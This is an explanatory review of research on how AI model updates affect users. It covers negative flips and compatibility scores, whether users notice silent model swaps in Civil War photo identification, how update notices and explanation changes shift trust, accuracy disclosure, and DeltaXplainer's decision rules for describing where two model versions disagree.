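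More recent work has not produced a dependable way to prevent flips. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examines the training a language model receives after its initial training. It concludes that merging models does not yet reliably reduce forgetting, and it recommends objectives that explicitly penalise changes from right to wrong, similar to the 2019 dissonance idea. It also corrects for chance in multiple-choice tests, so that lucky guesses the next version misses are not counted as lost knowledge. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) focuses on the gap between a model's score for the right answer and its scores for the alternatives, since small gaps make flips more likely.

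Another approach is to leave the new model as it is and try to detect, during use, when it gets wrong something the old model got right. Sheng and Lu examined five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but they also introduced new errors. The old models solved 121 to 296 of 500 programming problems, and each new model failed on 17 to 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of these errors, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics.

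No warning sign worked everywhere, and the best ones weakened in realistic conditions. On one multiple-choice test, the researchers used the new model's confidence to rank questions by the risk of a flip, meaning that the new model gets wrong a question the old model got right. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, this method ranked a flip above a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time. In use, nobody knows which questions those are, and without that information the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model gave a clear net gain in only one of three examples, of 1.8 percentage points on a 164-problem test, or about three problems. The researchers had also chosen the warning signs after seeing the results.

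In multiple-choice tests, flips occurred mostly where the old model had been unsure. On the 164-problem programming test, however, the old model's confidence was close to useless for predicting flips. A programmer who had learned to trust confident suggestions would therefore have had little protection from these updates.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another way to limit the damage, in a system that learns to decline questions it cannot answer. The underlying answers stay the same, so the system can only give its usual answer or abstain. The developers used held-out images to set the threshold for abstaining, based on how many correct answers the system would withhold. In the box-sorting game, a withheld correct answer would cost the player $0.04, because she would see that it was missing and press "compute". Accepting a wrong answer would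 leave her $0.20 worse off than accepting the right one.

Training the language model differently cannot prevent every regression, because many advisers also use a retriever, a component that searches for relevant documents. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the individual queries that get worse when developers replace the retriever. Organisations that rent a closed model cannot change its training or read the internal signals that Sheng and Lu used, but they can run their own past cases through both versions and calculate the compatibility score before switching.

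### What people have and have not tested

Only the box-sorting experiment tested compatible updates with people, and its researchers wrote Marvin's error rules by hand. The other studies evaluated their methods only on datasets: the dissonance loss (Bansal and colleagues), personalised weights (Martinez and colleagues), the compatibility adapter (Echterhoff and colleagues) and the return to the old model (Sheng and Lu). They measured model outputs, so they provide no evidence about users' trust, reliance or final decisions.

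The dataset results don't show how much users would benefit from raising the score from 0.7 to 0.9. In the experiment, any new errors followed a short rule. A retrained model may make new errors that follow no rule, which workers in the same game struggled to learn. Raising the score might therefore remove the errors users could have learned to expect and leave the ones they couldn't. Or users might benefit in proportion to the increase.

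### Objections to compatible updates

Hatherley objects that compatibility reduces performance, which works against an update meant to correct for dataset shift. The objection is strongest where the old model has become poor, as the Phi 1 result suggests, and weaker for moderate compatibility, which reduced performance only slightly in the 2019 tests. The method also matters, because training the new model to imitate the old one can preserve answers that have become wrong. A new-error penalty applied to recent, correctly labelled cases does not protect those answers, since it penalises only errors on cases the old model got right.

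His other objection is that developers may not know which answers were correct. Doctors have no universally accepted definition of sepsis or test for it, so the developer of a sepsis adviser cannot reliably count how many correct answers an update has kept. This is a serious problem for both the score and the loss, though it affects accuracy figures just as much. The developer can still count how often the two versions disagree and ask doctors to review a sample of the disagreements.

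Bansal and colleagues see compatibility as a complement to retraining users. They argue that a partly compatible update leaves less to explain, and that developers may accept a lower compatibility score if they have a good way to show people how the model changed. Calculating the score also helps with retraining, because a developer has to run both versions on the same cases. This produces a list of every correct answer the update lost, which the developer can use to write a change summary.

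## Unannounced model changes in historical photo identification

A list of lost correct answers helps users only if they receive it. Developers often replace a model without announcing it, so users have to notice the change themselves. *What Lies Beneath?* tests whether they can, in two studies of facial recognition used to identify people in American Civil War photographs. In an online experiment, the researchers switched between two models without telling participants. In a diary study, ten regular users of a photo identification website tried a new model alongside the one they already knew.

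### The online experiment

The researchers recruited 252 people through Prolific, a website that finds study participants. Each person completed eight searches. A search began with a portrait and a list of similar faces, which the model, acting as the adviser, ranked by a confidence score. Some lists contained no correct match. The participant opened at least three of the candidates next to the portrait and marked each one as the same person, a copy of the same picture, a different person, or unsure.

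Microsoft released the older model in 2017 and the newer one in 2021. On the study's 20 portraits, the newer model retrieved 76% of the correct matches on average, compared with 54% for the older one. It also returned fewer candidates, 20 per portrait instead of 378.

The software chose a model at random for almost every search, so the adviser could change at any point and then change back. After each search, participants rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100. They then judged how similar it was to the previous search's model, while a screen showed the waiting time, the number of candidates and their own accuracy rating for both searches. According to an earlier draft of *What Lies Beneath?*, they knew from the start that each search would use one of two models. That makes the test easier than a real silent update, where nobody asks users to look for a change.

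### How often people noticed

Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons. They reported a change 57.0% of the time when the model had changed and 61.6% of the time when it had not.

The researchers conclude that people were better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing had changed. A simpler explanation is that people tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed. Judging from the published percentages, the model changed in about 56% of comparisons, so anyone who answered "different" every time would have been right more often than the average participant.

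The portraits seem to have influenced the answers more than the models did. Each participant saw one portrait twice in a row, with a different model each time. Only 37.7% of participants reported this change, although it should have been the easiest to spot because the portrait stayed the same. Taking these cases out of the total gives the following breakdown, in which the 64% is an estimate calculated from the published figures.

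| Portrait | Model | Participants who reported a change |
|---|---|---|
| New | Changed | about 64% |
| New | Unchanged | 62% |
| Same as before | Changed | 38% |

When the portrait was new, people reported a change about equally often whether or not the model had changed. The results for the repeated portrait are harder to interpret because the researchers never repeated a portrait with the same model, so nobody knows how many people would have reported a change when nothing had changed. If 10% would have, for instance, then some participants did detect the switch.

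The benchmark results suggest why the switch was hard to see, at least for someone who looked mainly at the top few faces. For ten of the 20 portraits, both models ranked a correct match first. For another four, neither model found one. The results differed only for the remaining six, where the new model ranked a correct match first and the old model ranked it 19th or lower, or missed it.

Asking the same questions repeatedly is a more reliable way to find unannounced changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports daily tests of this kind, which detected shifts in chatbots' answers that lasted several days.

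### The cues they used

The researchers expected people to tell the models apart by waiting time and the number of candidates. Searches normally took three to five seconds, but the researchers added a 12-second delay to some of them. In two of the four experimental groups, one model was always slow and the other always fast, so a participant could have identified every switch from the waiting time alone. The number of candidates was also a strong clue, since the old model returned more than 100 for 12 of the 20 portraits and the new model did so for only one.

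Neither clue significantly predicted what participants answered. They relied on their own impression of accuracy, and were more likely to answer "different" when they had rated the two searches further apart. (The final paper interprets the sign of this effect in two incompatible ways, but the draft's account fits both the figure and the conclusion.)

These impressions depended heavily on how many matches participants thought they had found. Ratings were about 24 points higher for each additional candidate they marked as the same person, and the analysis did not separate correct matches from mistaken ones. An easy portrait could therefore make either model look good, and a participant who went from an easy portrait to a hard one could mistake the change in difficulty for a model update.

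Participants rated the new model higher than the old one on average (33.6 versus 18.3), without knowing which they were using. The difference appeared over 2,016 searches, but it was too small to help one person compare two searches.

### Effects on accuracy and behaviour

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches that participants found, out of those on the list | 56.1% | 62.6% |
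| Participants' declared matches that were correct | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Wrong candidates that participants accepted when the list had no correct match | 25.4% | 27.5% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The researchers call the improvement marginal and, in one summary, say there was no measurable improvement. Both descriptions understate what the new model contributed, because the first row counts only matches that the model had already retrieved. For four portraits, the new model retrieved a correct match and the old one did not, so nobody could have identified those people with the old model. The old model's 56.1% excludes those searches.

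Participants found roughly 30% of the correct matches with the old model and 48% with the new one, estimated by multiplying the share of matches each model retrieved by the share of those that participants then found. That is about one and a half times as many, and people using the new model didn't know that anything had changed. A silent update can evidently help users when the adviser's job is to find candidates, because users benefit from a better list even if their beliefs about the model are out of date.

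The more accurate model did not reduce over-reliance. When the list contained no correct match, participants accepted about a quarter of the wrong candidates they judged, whichever model they had.

With the new model, participants scrolled through 11.6 fewer candidates per search, opened one fewer for close comparison and finished 16.7 seconds sooner. The shorter lists probably explain most of these differences. Participants also spent 0.61 seconds longer on each comparison, and their odds of declaring a match were 46% higher.

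Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to how participants searched. Those who believed it scrolled through about two more candidates, but they did not open significantly more of them or spend significantly more time searching. The scrolling result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it was one of several tests. The small effect makes sense, because people can suspect a change without knowing what to do differently. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, similarly found that an update to an adviser's explanations did not affect people's tendency to adopt its recommendations, although it could shift their trust and satisfaction.

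The experiment does not measure the burden of relearning. Workers in the box-sorting game spent 75 rounds learning one adviser's errors before it changed. The participants in this experiment had only eight searches with two alternating models, and they did not get better at telling the models apart. People who use one model for years might be better at noticing a change.

### Ten regular users and a switch

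The diary study involved people with that kind of experience and took place on Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website that combines facial recognition with its users' knowledge. In *Photo Sleuth*, Mohanty, Thames and colleagues (2019) evaluated the site one month and 11 months after launch and found that it helped people identify unknown portraits. The site's users had worked with the 2017 model for nearly five years when the site added the 2021 model in April 2023. A button on the search page let them switch between the two sets of results.

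The researchers recruited ten active users and told them that a new model was available, but not how it differed. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photos of their choice with both models and recorded which one was more useful and why. The users preferred the new model for 54 photos and the old one for 27. For the other 19, they chose both or neither. Seven of the ten users favoured the new model overall. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average usefulness score was 59.6 for the new model and 49.1 for the old one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

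Users cared a great deal about the length of the result lists. One user got 574 results from the old model and 17 from the new one, and found the long list overwhelming. Another enjoyed long lists because a match might be far down and the other faces sometimes led to interesting stories. Two users wanted to keep both models.

Some users made more rigorous use of the switch by testing photos for which they already knew the right answer. One submitted a portrait of a general he could already identify. The old model did not find the general, and the new model ranked him first. Another tried photos that he knew showed the same person from different angles and in different conditions. These users could tell which model was better on a given photo, whereas with an unidentified portrait they could see only that the lists differed.

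Users also formed theories about how the models worked, many of which conflicted. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought it sometimes relied only on facial hair. Two believed the old model gave particular weight to hats. Some felt the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. The longer list may have given that impression.

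One user uploaded photos of two brothers with their surname written on the back. The new model put one brother at the top of the other's results, and the user concluded that it could read the writing. Brothers often look alike, so facial similarity could explain this just as well. The user could have tested the theory by covering the name and searching again. With the switch, users could easily see differences between the models, but not what caused them.

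### Side-by-side access as a way to recalibrate

Letting users run the same case through both versions avoids the main difficulty in the online experiment, where about three quarters of the model changes came with a new portrait. It can also show them which cases to check. In the earlier example of the doctor with 1,000 patients, the old model was wrong about 50 younger patients and the new one is wrong about 20 elderly ones. The two models disagree on those 70 patients and are both right about the other 930. If the doctor could see both predictions, she could catch every error by checking 70 patients instead of the 800 she used to check, and she would soon learn which model to trust for which age group.

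Real models would share some errors, and comparing their answers would not reveal those to her. The method also suits yes-or-no predictions better than ranked lists of faces. In one search on the website, the old model returned 598 candidates and the new one 28. Someone who goes through both lists loses the time that the new model could have saved. A developer could save some of this time by showing the old version's answer only when it differs, or by providing the switch only for a few weeks after an update.

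A switch may also let people pick the answer they prefer. Suppose a collector hopes that a portrait shows a famous officer, and each model has a 25% chance of offering a lookalike that she would wrongly accept. If the models make their mistakes independently, access to both raises her chance of being fooled to 44%. The increase would probably be smaller for related models, which are likely to share many mistakes. After seeing both sets of results, the diary users chose a favourite for 81 of the 100 photos, often because the faces looked more similar. The researchers did not measure whether the identifications were correct, so the diaries do not show whether the switch improved or worsened decisions.

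Users who choose their own cases may also miss the informative ones. Only six of the experiment's 20 portraits would have shown the new model's advantage at the top of the list. Developers can select informative cases for users. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, for example, some participants watched the old and new versions of a game-playing agent in the situation where the two versions' scores differed most.

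### What the researchers recommend

The earlier draft of *What Lies Beneath?* recommends that developers announce updates and include training with examples. It also recommends that they let users switch between models, and perhaps adjust the models to their own needs, and that they provide a "playground" for experimenting and a forum for sharing what users learn. The final paper adds that announcements should describe practical effects on the user's work instead of just promising better accuracy. It also suggests software that detects superficial checking and offers guidance.

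The researchers deployed only the switch, and they did not compare people who had it with people who did not. The diary users knew which model was new, which amounted to a minimal notice, but this does not show whether explicit notices work. Comparing them with the participants in the online experiment would not show this either, because the diary users had far more experience, chose their own photos and could see both models' results. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about chatbot releases, likewise recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible.

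A direct test of the switch would be fairly simple. Researchers could give it to a random half of a site's users, include some portraits whose identities are already known, and count correct and mistaken identifications in each group. They would also need to record how often people switch and how long each search takes, which the diary study did not do. They could then remove the old model to test whether users had recalibrated, by checking whether those who had compared the two models made better use of the new one.

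## Telling users that the model was updated

The participants in the photo experiment could hardly tell when the researchers had switched models. A one-sentence notice from the developer saves users from having to detect an update themselves, but they still have to work out how it affects the next piece of advice. Two experiments show how people do this. In one, participants saw a message about an update after a run of errors. In the other, an announced update changed the adviser's explanations but not its recommendations.

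### An update message after a run of errors

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people whether an AI had named pictures correctly. Half of them saw shapes and half saw animals. In each group, 15 of the 30 pictures were familiar, such as a triangle or a cat. The other 15 were obscure animals such as the markhor, or shapes that the researchers had invented and given names like "Scleratice". Participants received no feedback, so they could catch errors only on pictures they knew. They judged the AI's answers correctly for 99.7% of familiar shapes and 90.4% of familiar animals, but for only about half of the unfamiliar shapes and animals.

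The researchers scripted the AI to be right in 80% of the first ten trials, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. After each block of ten, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. The second block lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task.

Before the last block, four groups of participants each read a different message, worded as if the AI had written it, and a fifth group saw no message. Each group had 30 people per task. Every message began by saying that the participant seemed to mistrust the AI's recent answers and ended with the hope that the participant could trust it again. The apology expressed regret for any mistakes, the denial said that the answers had been right, and the promise was to do better. The update message said that the AI's performance depended on its machine learning model and added, "This model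 has just been updated", but it did not say that the new model was better.

The table shows how each message changed trust after the last block, compared with no message and adjusted for each person's earlier trust. Pareek and colleagues published the first row, and the other rows were calculated by subtraction, using their comparisons between messages.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
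| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update message raised trust by about as much as the bad block had lowered it. It did significantly better than no message, the promise and the denial in both tasks (p ≤ 0.002 for each comparison). The evidence is weaker for the apology, which did significantly better than the denial but beat no message by less than twice the standard error. Pareek and colleagues also report no significant difference between the apology and the update message. They rank the update first and the apology second, which matches the averages in both tasks, but groups of 30 are too small to establish that order.

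To make the update believable, the researchers added a six-second pause after the update message but not after the others. This favoured the update message and meant that the groups differed in more than wording, though the pause seems unlikely to explain a difference of 0.7 points.

### Trust above its starting level

In the group that received no message, trust recovered only partly when accuracy returned to 80%. In the update group, average trust ended higher than after the first block, although the AI's accuracy was the same in both blocks and for every group.

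Some of this recovery is reasonable. A participant who attributes all 30 answers to one adviser has seen it get 18 right, or 60%. If she knows that a new model produced the last ten, she has good reason to count only those, of which eight were right. Her estimate is then 80%, the same as after the first block. So a notice can justify a return to the starting level. To rate the new model higher than that, she needs another reason, such as a belief that updates generally improve the model.

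Several participants described that belief. One wrote, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements", and another trusted the AI almost completely again after reading of technical improvements, although the message had mentioned only an update. Others regained trust only once they saw the AI doing better. Pareek and colleagues suggest that the message also let people blame the old model, so the errors no longer looked like deceit. The promise gave them no such explanation for the errors, and some participants pointed out that an AI had presumably been doing its best already.

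In this comparison, a sentence with no information about accuracy raised trust in an adviser whose accuracy was the same for everyone. It is hard to say whether the extra trust was excessive, because a score of 4 out of 7 has no agreed equivalent in percentage accuracy, and participants may have trusted an 80% adviser too little at the start.

However, participants who took the update as good news were right, because the AI's accuracy had risen from 20% to 80%. The researchers also delayed the AI's first mistake in the last block until the seventh trial, because early errors do more damage to trust. Participants who expected an improvement therefore first saw six correct answers in a row, a better start than many real updates would have.

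The experiment had no group that received a false or premature notice, which might work quite differently. Testing this would take four groups, with and without a notice, and with and without a real improvement. If the AI had kept misnaming cats and triangles after announcing an update, participants would probably have noticed within a few trials. One participant in the apology group lost trust again when the AI failed to recognise a cow. Participants could not have told that the notice was false from the unfamiliar pictures, and people most need an adviser in cases like these.

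### Whether people followed the advice

Pareek and colleagues also recorded whether participants agreed with the AI on each picture. On unfamiliar pictures, agreement comes close to measuring reliance, since participants had almost nothing else to go on. The odds of agreeing were 1.62 times as high in the shape task, and 1.56 times as high in the animal task, if the AI had been right rather than wrong about the familiar picture just before. (The published coefficient for animals, 0.576, would imply 1.78, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.) In the shape task, someone who agreed half the time after seeing the AI make an error would agree about 62% of the time after seeing it get a picture right.

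This analysis leaves out the messages, so the large effect of the update message has been shown only for stated trust. The update group may have followed the AI's advice more often in the last block, or they may have rated it more highly but behaved like everybody else. The data could be used to check this, because each group gave 300 answers about unfamiliar pictures in that block across the two tasks. Pareek and colleagues also do not report whether any message helped people judge the AI's answers correctly.

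The habit of judging unfamiliar cases by familiar ones served participants fairly well here, because the AI's accuracy rose and fell on both kinds of picture at once. Pareek and colleagues warn that the habit can mislead when accuracy differs between the two. Someone who reads an update notice and wants to test the new version will probably try cases where she knows the answer. If the update improved the AI on those cases and made it worse on the rest, she will be wrongly reassured about the cases where it got worse.

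Early impressions also lasted. Among people who got the same message and had the same trust after the bad block, those who had been one point more trusting after the first block were still about half a point more trusting at the end. If people had started afresh each time the adviser changed, this difference would have disappeared.

### An announced update that changed only the explanations

Wang and Yin gave everyone the same update notice and varied what came after it. In their first experiment, online workers decided whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous. For each mushroom, they guessed, saw the AI's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it, and then made a final choice. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced that the model was updating, gave participants a questionnaire and had them wait another ten seconds.

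The researchers had prepared three new versions, which made identical predictions on the remaining 15 mushrooms but highlighted different features. They measured the difference by feature agreement, the share of highlighted features that the old and new versions have in common. For example, if the old version highlighted a smooth cap and close gills, and the new one highlighted close gills and stalk shape, agreement would be 0.5. Agreement averaged 1.0 across the 15 mushrooms for one group, 0.6 for another and 0.1 for the third.

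Few people know which features of a mushroom matter, so Wang and Yin ran two more experiments on loan defaults, a subject participants had opinions about. In a pilot survey of 184 people, most considered some features relevant, such as income and credit score, and others irrelevant, such as the borrower's home state. In one loan experiment, the old model's explanations were silly. For instance, one explanation for predicting that a borrower would repay was that they lived in California and had opened their first credit account in August. The more the explanations changed, the more sensible they became. In the other experiment, the old explanations were sensible and the changes made them worse.

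The table compares people whose explanations changed most with people whose explanations stayed the same. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Valid participants | Stated trust | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |
| Loans, explanations became more sensible | 394 | +0.266 (−0.004 to 0.530) | +0.378 (0.124 to 0.631) |
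| Loans, explanations became less sensible | 412 | −0.203 (−0.412 to 0.015) | −0.385 (−0.598 to −0.169) |

The evidence is stronger for satisfaction than for trust, because both trust intervals just include zero. The effects were larger among participants who had learned how the old model worked, meaning they answered all three questionnaire questions correctly. In that group, trust rose by 0.523 when the explanations improved and fell by 0.521 when they got worse, and neither interval includes zero.

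Participants could generally tell that the explanations had changed. When the loan explanations became more sensible, participants who saw the greatest change reported more change than those who saw none (0.422, interval 0.174 to 0.688). The mushroom result was weaker (0.202, with an interval that just includes zero). In the experiment where the explanations got worse, only participants who had understood the old model reliably noticed.

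None of the three experiments found a reliable effect on reliance, which Wang and Yin measured by how often the final decision matched the AI's prediction. That measure also counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. A stricter measure, the share of initial disagreements in which a person switched to the AI's answer, changed in a broadly similar way from one half to the other (correlations of 0.63 to 0.69).

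Carrying on as before was sensible here because the predictions were the same in every group. A participant who ignored the new explanations and kept following the advice lost nothing compared with anyone else. Stated trust changed with no difference in accuracy to justify it, so a developer who surveyed these users after the update would have recorded a success in one loan experiment and a failure in the other.

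Wang and Yin argue that because such conspicuous changes had no detectable effect on reliance, subtler, more realistic ones are also unlikely to affect it. This argument would be more convincing if most participants had known the old model well. Only 27% to 29% in each experiment answered all three questions about it correctly, and the rest had less to unlearn. The null result did hold among those who knew it, though. Participants had no feedback on outcomes and made only 15 decisions after the update, so the result is weak evidence about a user who sees strange explanations for months.

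Every group knew about the update, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of the notice. They leave open whether people would have reacted more strongly to the same changes without any warning.

### Do people assume that updates are improvements?

Wang and Yin also found, for both mushrooms and loans, that the more a participant thought the explanations had changed, the more she agreed that the new model seemed more accurate. The researchers conjecture that people assume by default that an update is an improvement, much as advertisements present each new generation of a product as better than the last, and then guess how much the model has improved from how much it has visibly changed.

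The pattern fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it. The analysis covers only the participants who had understood the old model, 98 to 120 in each experiment. Both judgements came from the same closing questionnaire, in which participants rated how far they agreed with statements, so anyone inclined to agree would have scored high on both. Participants might also have decided that the model was better and then inferred that it worked differently. The loan experiments also show that the default is easy to override. When the new explanations clashed with what participants knew about lending, they became less inclined to think accuracy had risen.

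*Assessing Policy Updates*, the study in which participants corrected a game-playing agent and then compared its old and new versions, makes the bolder claim that users often keep trusting an AI after an update has lowered its performance. It cites a 2020 conference paper by Zhang, Liao and colleagues, listed as *Effect of model updates on user trust in AI systems*, but gives no task, sample size or result from that paper. Elsewhere it adds a second reference, a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues about explanations and team performance. That paper does not concern updates, and Wang and Yin list it among studies of a model that stays the same. Pareek and colleagues, who review earlier research on how trust develops and recovers, do not cite the 2020 paper. The claim may well be true, but readers cannot judge from these references how often users keep trusting a worse model or how large the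 effect is.

The study's own results are better evidence. Before every comparison, the researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. One group then watched both versions on the board where they had just corrected the agent. When the update had lowered the agent's average score over 18 boards, this group chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates despite the warning.

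Optimism is only one possible reason. Some participants may have accurately judged what they saw, since the agent's behaviour on a single board can improve while its average score gets worse. Accepting updates was also reasonable, because 65% of updates raised the average score in another group, where the software installed every update automatically. A person who assumes that each update is an improvement will usually be right but will misjudge every harmful one.

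That other group received only a text notice after each round, so it is the study's closest test of notices alone. Its members could not reject updates, so nobody knows which ones they would have accepted. At the end they rated the agent's skill at 3.09 on a scale where 4 meant "as good as me", the lowest average the study reports for any group. The five notices evidently did not give them a high opinion of the agent, but they had also watched their agents play, and those agents were weaker because the group could not reject bad updates.

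Earlier research that Wang and Yin cite is also mixed. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) found that novices may expect a model to correct its errors on its own, whereas Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that giving feedback to improve a model can lower people's trust in it. It therefore seems that users tend to assume a model has improved unless they can see something wrong. This assumption is likely to do the most harm when users can't see the errors, as with the unfamiliar pictures.

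### Stating how accurate the adviser is

A developer could publish the adviser's measured accuracy so that users have less to guess. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an adviser that did not change. Participants read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. They guessed which contestant was honest in each transcript, then saw guesses from an AI (GPT-4) and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. They told some participants this accuracy rate (20%, 40% or 60%) but not others.

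Participants who weren't told the 20% adviser's accuracy got significantly fewer answers right with its help than they had alone. Those who were told relied on the AI less and avoided this loss. Disclosure also reduced reliance on the 40% adviser, which did not improve on participants' own answers in either condition. The 60% adviser helped participants significantly, and equally whether or not they knew its accuracy.

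Bhattacharya and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Let *p*ᵢ be the person's own chance of being right, *p*ₑ the accuracy she expects of the AI, and *p*ₐ its actual accuracy. Without disclosure, she switches to the AI's answer if *p*ₑ is greater than *p*ᵢ. With disclosure, she switches if *p*ₐ is greater than *p*ᵢ. Suppose she would be right 45% of the time alone and expects 60% from the AI:

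| Actual accuracy of the AI | Her result without disclosure | Her result with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 45% |
| 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |

The accuracy figure is useful to a user only when it changes what she does, which happens when her own accuracy lies between the accuracy she expected of the AI and its real accuracy. The researchers also asked participants what they expected of the AI, and concluded that they relied too much on the weaker advisers because they expected too much of them.

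This implies that an accuracy figure for an updated model is most useful when the model has become less accurate than its users and they do not know it. Developers also have the least reason to publish the figure in that case. The figure does little for the readmission doctor, because she cannot tell from an average that the new errors are all among elderly patients.

Conditions in the experiment were also more favourable to disclosure than those in most workplaces. The published rate was exactly right for the five transcripts each participant saw, whereas a developer's figure comes from test data that may not resemble a particular hospital's patients. Stated figures may also matter less as people see how accurate the model is. Pareek and colleagues cite research by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) in which the accuracy people observed affected their trust regardless of the accuracy the researchers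 had stated.

Still, of the experiments described here, this is the only one in which something users learned about an adviser measurably changed both their reliance and the quality of their decisions. The update message in the picture-naming tasks raised stated trust, but no results were reported for reliance or decision quality. Disclosing the 20% figure had the opposite purpose. It gave people a reason to rely on the AI less, and they did.

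### What a bare notice leaves the user to find out

A bare notice gives the user only the date of the update. The successes and errors she saw before then came from a different model, so both deserve less weight. The participants who forgave the AI its bad block discounted its errors. The readmission doctor's case depends on discounting successes, which is harder because it means giving up a habit that has worked. No experiment described here tested whether a notice can persuade people to do that.

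A clinician cannot learn from the notice whether the new model is better, or for which patients. Adding that updates sometimes do harm would be honest but might not be enough, because the players who accepted most of the harmful updates had read such a warning every time. The payoffs in the box-sorting game suggest that it would help more to say whether the new version makes errors that the old one did not.

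Without that sentence, she can treat the notice as a signal to start checking again. Suppose the new model is wrong about 10% of elderly patients. If she examines the next *n* of them herself and her own judgement is sound, her chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which reaches 90% at 22 patients. That is a manageable amount of work if she knows to look at elderly patients. The notice gives her no reason to choose them over any other group, and if she thinks of her patients in ten groups, the same precaution takes 220 checks after every update.

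## Explaining and demonstrating what changed between versions

A doctor who knows only that her AI adviser has changed may need 220 checks to find the patients on whom it now fails. If she knows which group to examine, 22 will probably be enough. A change summary can point her to that group. Developers can write the summary as rules, a list of features that matter more or less than before, or ordinary prose. They can also show users both versions at work. Researchers have mostly tested these methods against the models themselves rather than with users. The exception is an experiment with demonstrations, in which 280 people judged whether updates had helped.

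### From disagreements to a rule

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents DeltaXplainer, a program that writes rules describing where two versions of a yes-or-no model disagree. It needs access only to the models' answers, not their inner workings. It pools the two versions' training data, runs both versions on every case and marks whether they disagree. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, to predict that mark. Finally, it turns each branch that ends in "disagree" into a rule, merging repeated tests on one feature into a range.

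Take nine invented loan applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Old version | New version | Disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £22,000 | 1 | refuse | refuse | no |
| 2 | £26,000 | 6 | refuse | refuse | no |
| 3 | £32,000 | 1 | approve | refuse | yes |
| 4 | £35,000 | 5 | approve | approve | no |
| 5 | £38,000 | 1 | approve | refuse | yes |
| 6 | £41,000 | 8 | approve | approve | no |
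| 7 | £44,000 | 1 | approve | refuse | yes |
| 8 | £52,000 | 1 | approve | approve | no |
| 9 | £60,000 | 4 | approve | approve | no |

The tree first separates people with less than 2.5 years in their job, because all three disagreements are among them. Within that group, it splits off those earning below £27,000 or above £48,000, with each threshold set halfway between two adjacent applicants' incomes. Combining these tests gives the rule that the versions disagree about applicants who have spent less than 2.5 years in their job and earn between £27,000 and £48,000.

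A loan officer can't act on that yet, because the rule leaves out which version approves and which refuses. DeltaXplainer marks only that the answers differ, so the developer has to add the direction from the table. The officer also needs to know which version is right. Suppose the lender finds 100 past borrowers who match the rule, all of whom got loans. If 90 repaid, the old version was right about 90 of them and the new one about ten. If only 40 repaid, the new version was right more often. The rule is the same in both cases, but the officer should question the new refusals in the first case and probably accept them in the second. (A default usually costs a lender more than a missed loan, so the counts alone may not settle it.)

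With repayment records like the first set, the developer could write a note that an officer could use: "If the applicant has under 2.5 years in the job and earns £27,000 to £48,000, the new version refuses loans that the old one approved. Of 100 past borrowers like this, 90 repaid. Review these refusals yourself."

Repayment records will often be missing when the new version approves a group that the old one refused, because few people in that group ever received a loan and nobody knows whether the rest would have repaid. Where outcomes do exist, a developer could mark only the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, then fit the tree to those. The tree's rules would describe new errors directly, but it would have fewer examples to learn from.

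### When a few rules are enough

Rida and colleagues tested DeltaXplainer on data about electricity prices, forest cover and artificial loan applications. They altered the second part of each dataset by adding small amounts of noise, shuffling feature values between cases, or shifting some features sharply. They trained an old model on the first part alone and a new one on both parts. The table gives the electricity results, averaged over ten runs. Precision is how often the versions disagree on cases that match the rules, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules cover.

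| Alteration | Smallest group a rule may cover | Rules | Conditions per rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp shift | one case | 45.0 | 6.9 | 86% | 84% |
| Sharp shift | 1% of cases | 7.5 | 4.4 | 86% | 82% |
| Shuffled values | one case | 549.6 | 8.7 | 55% | 51% |
| Shuffled values | 1% of cases | 30.3 | 5.5 | 57% | 51% |
| Small noise | one case | 61.5 | 7.6 | 39% | 39% |
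| Small noise | 1% of cases | 2.0 | 4.6 | 52% | 25% |

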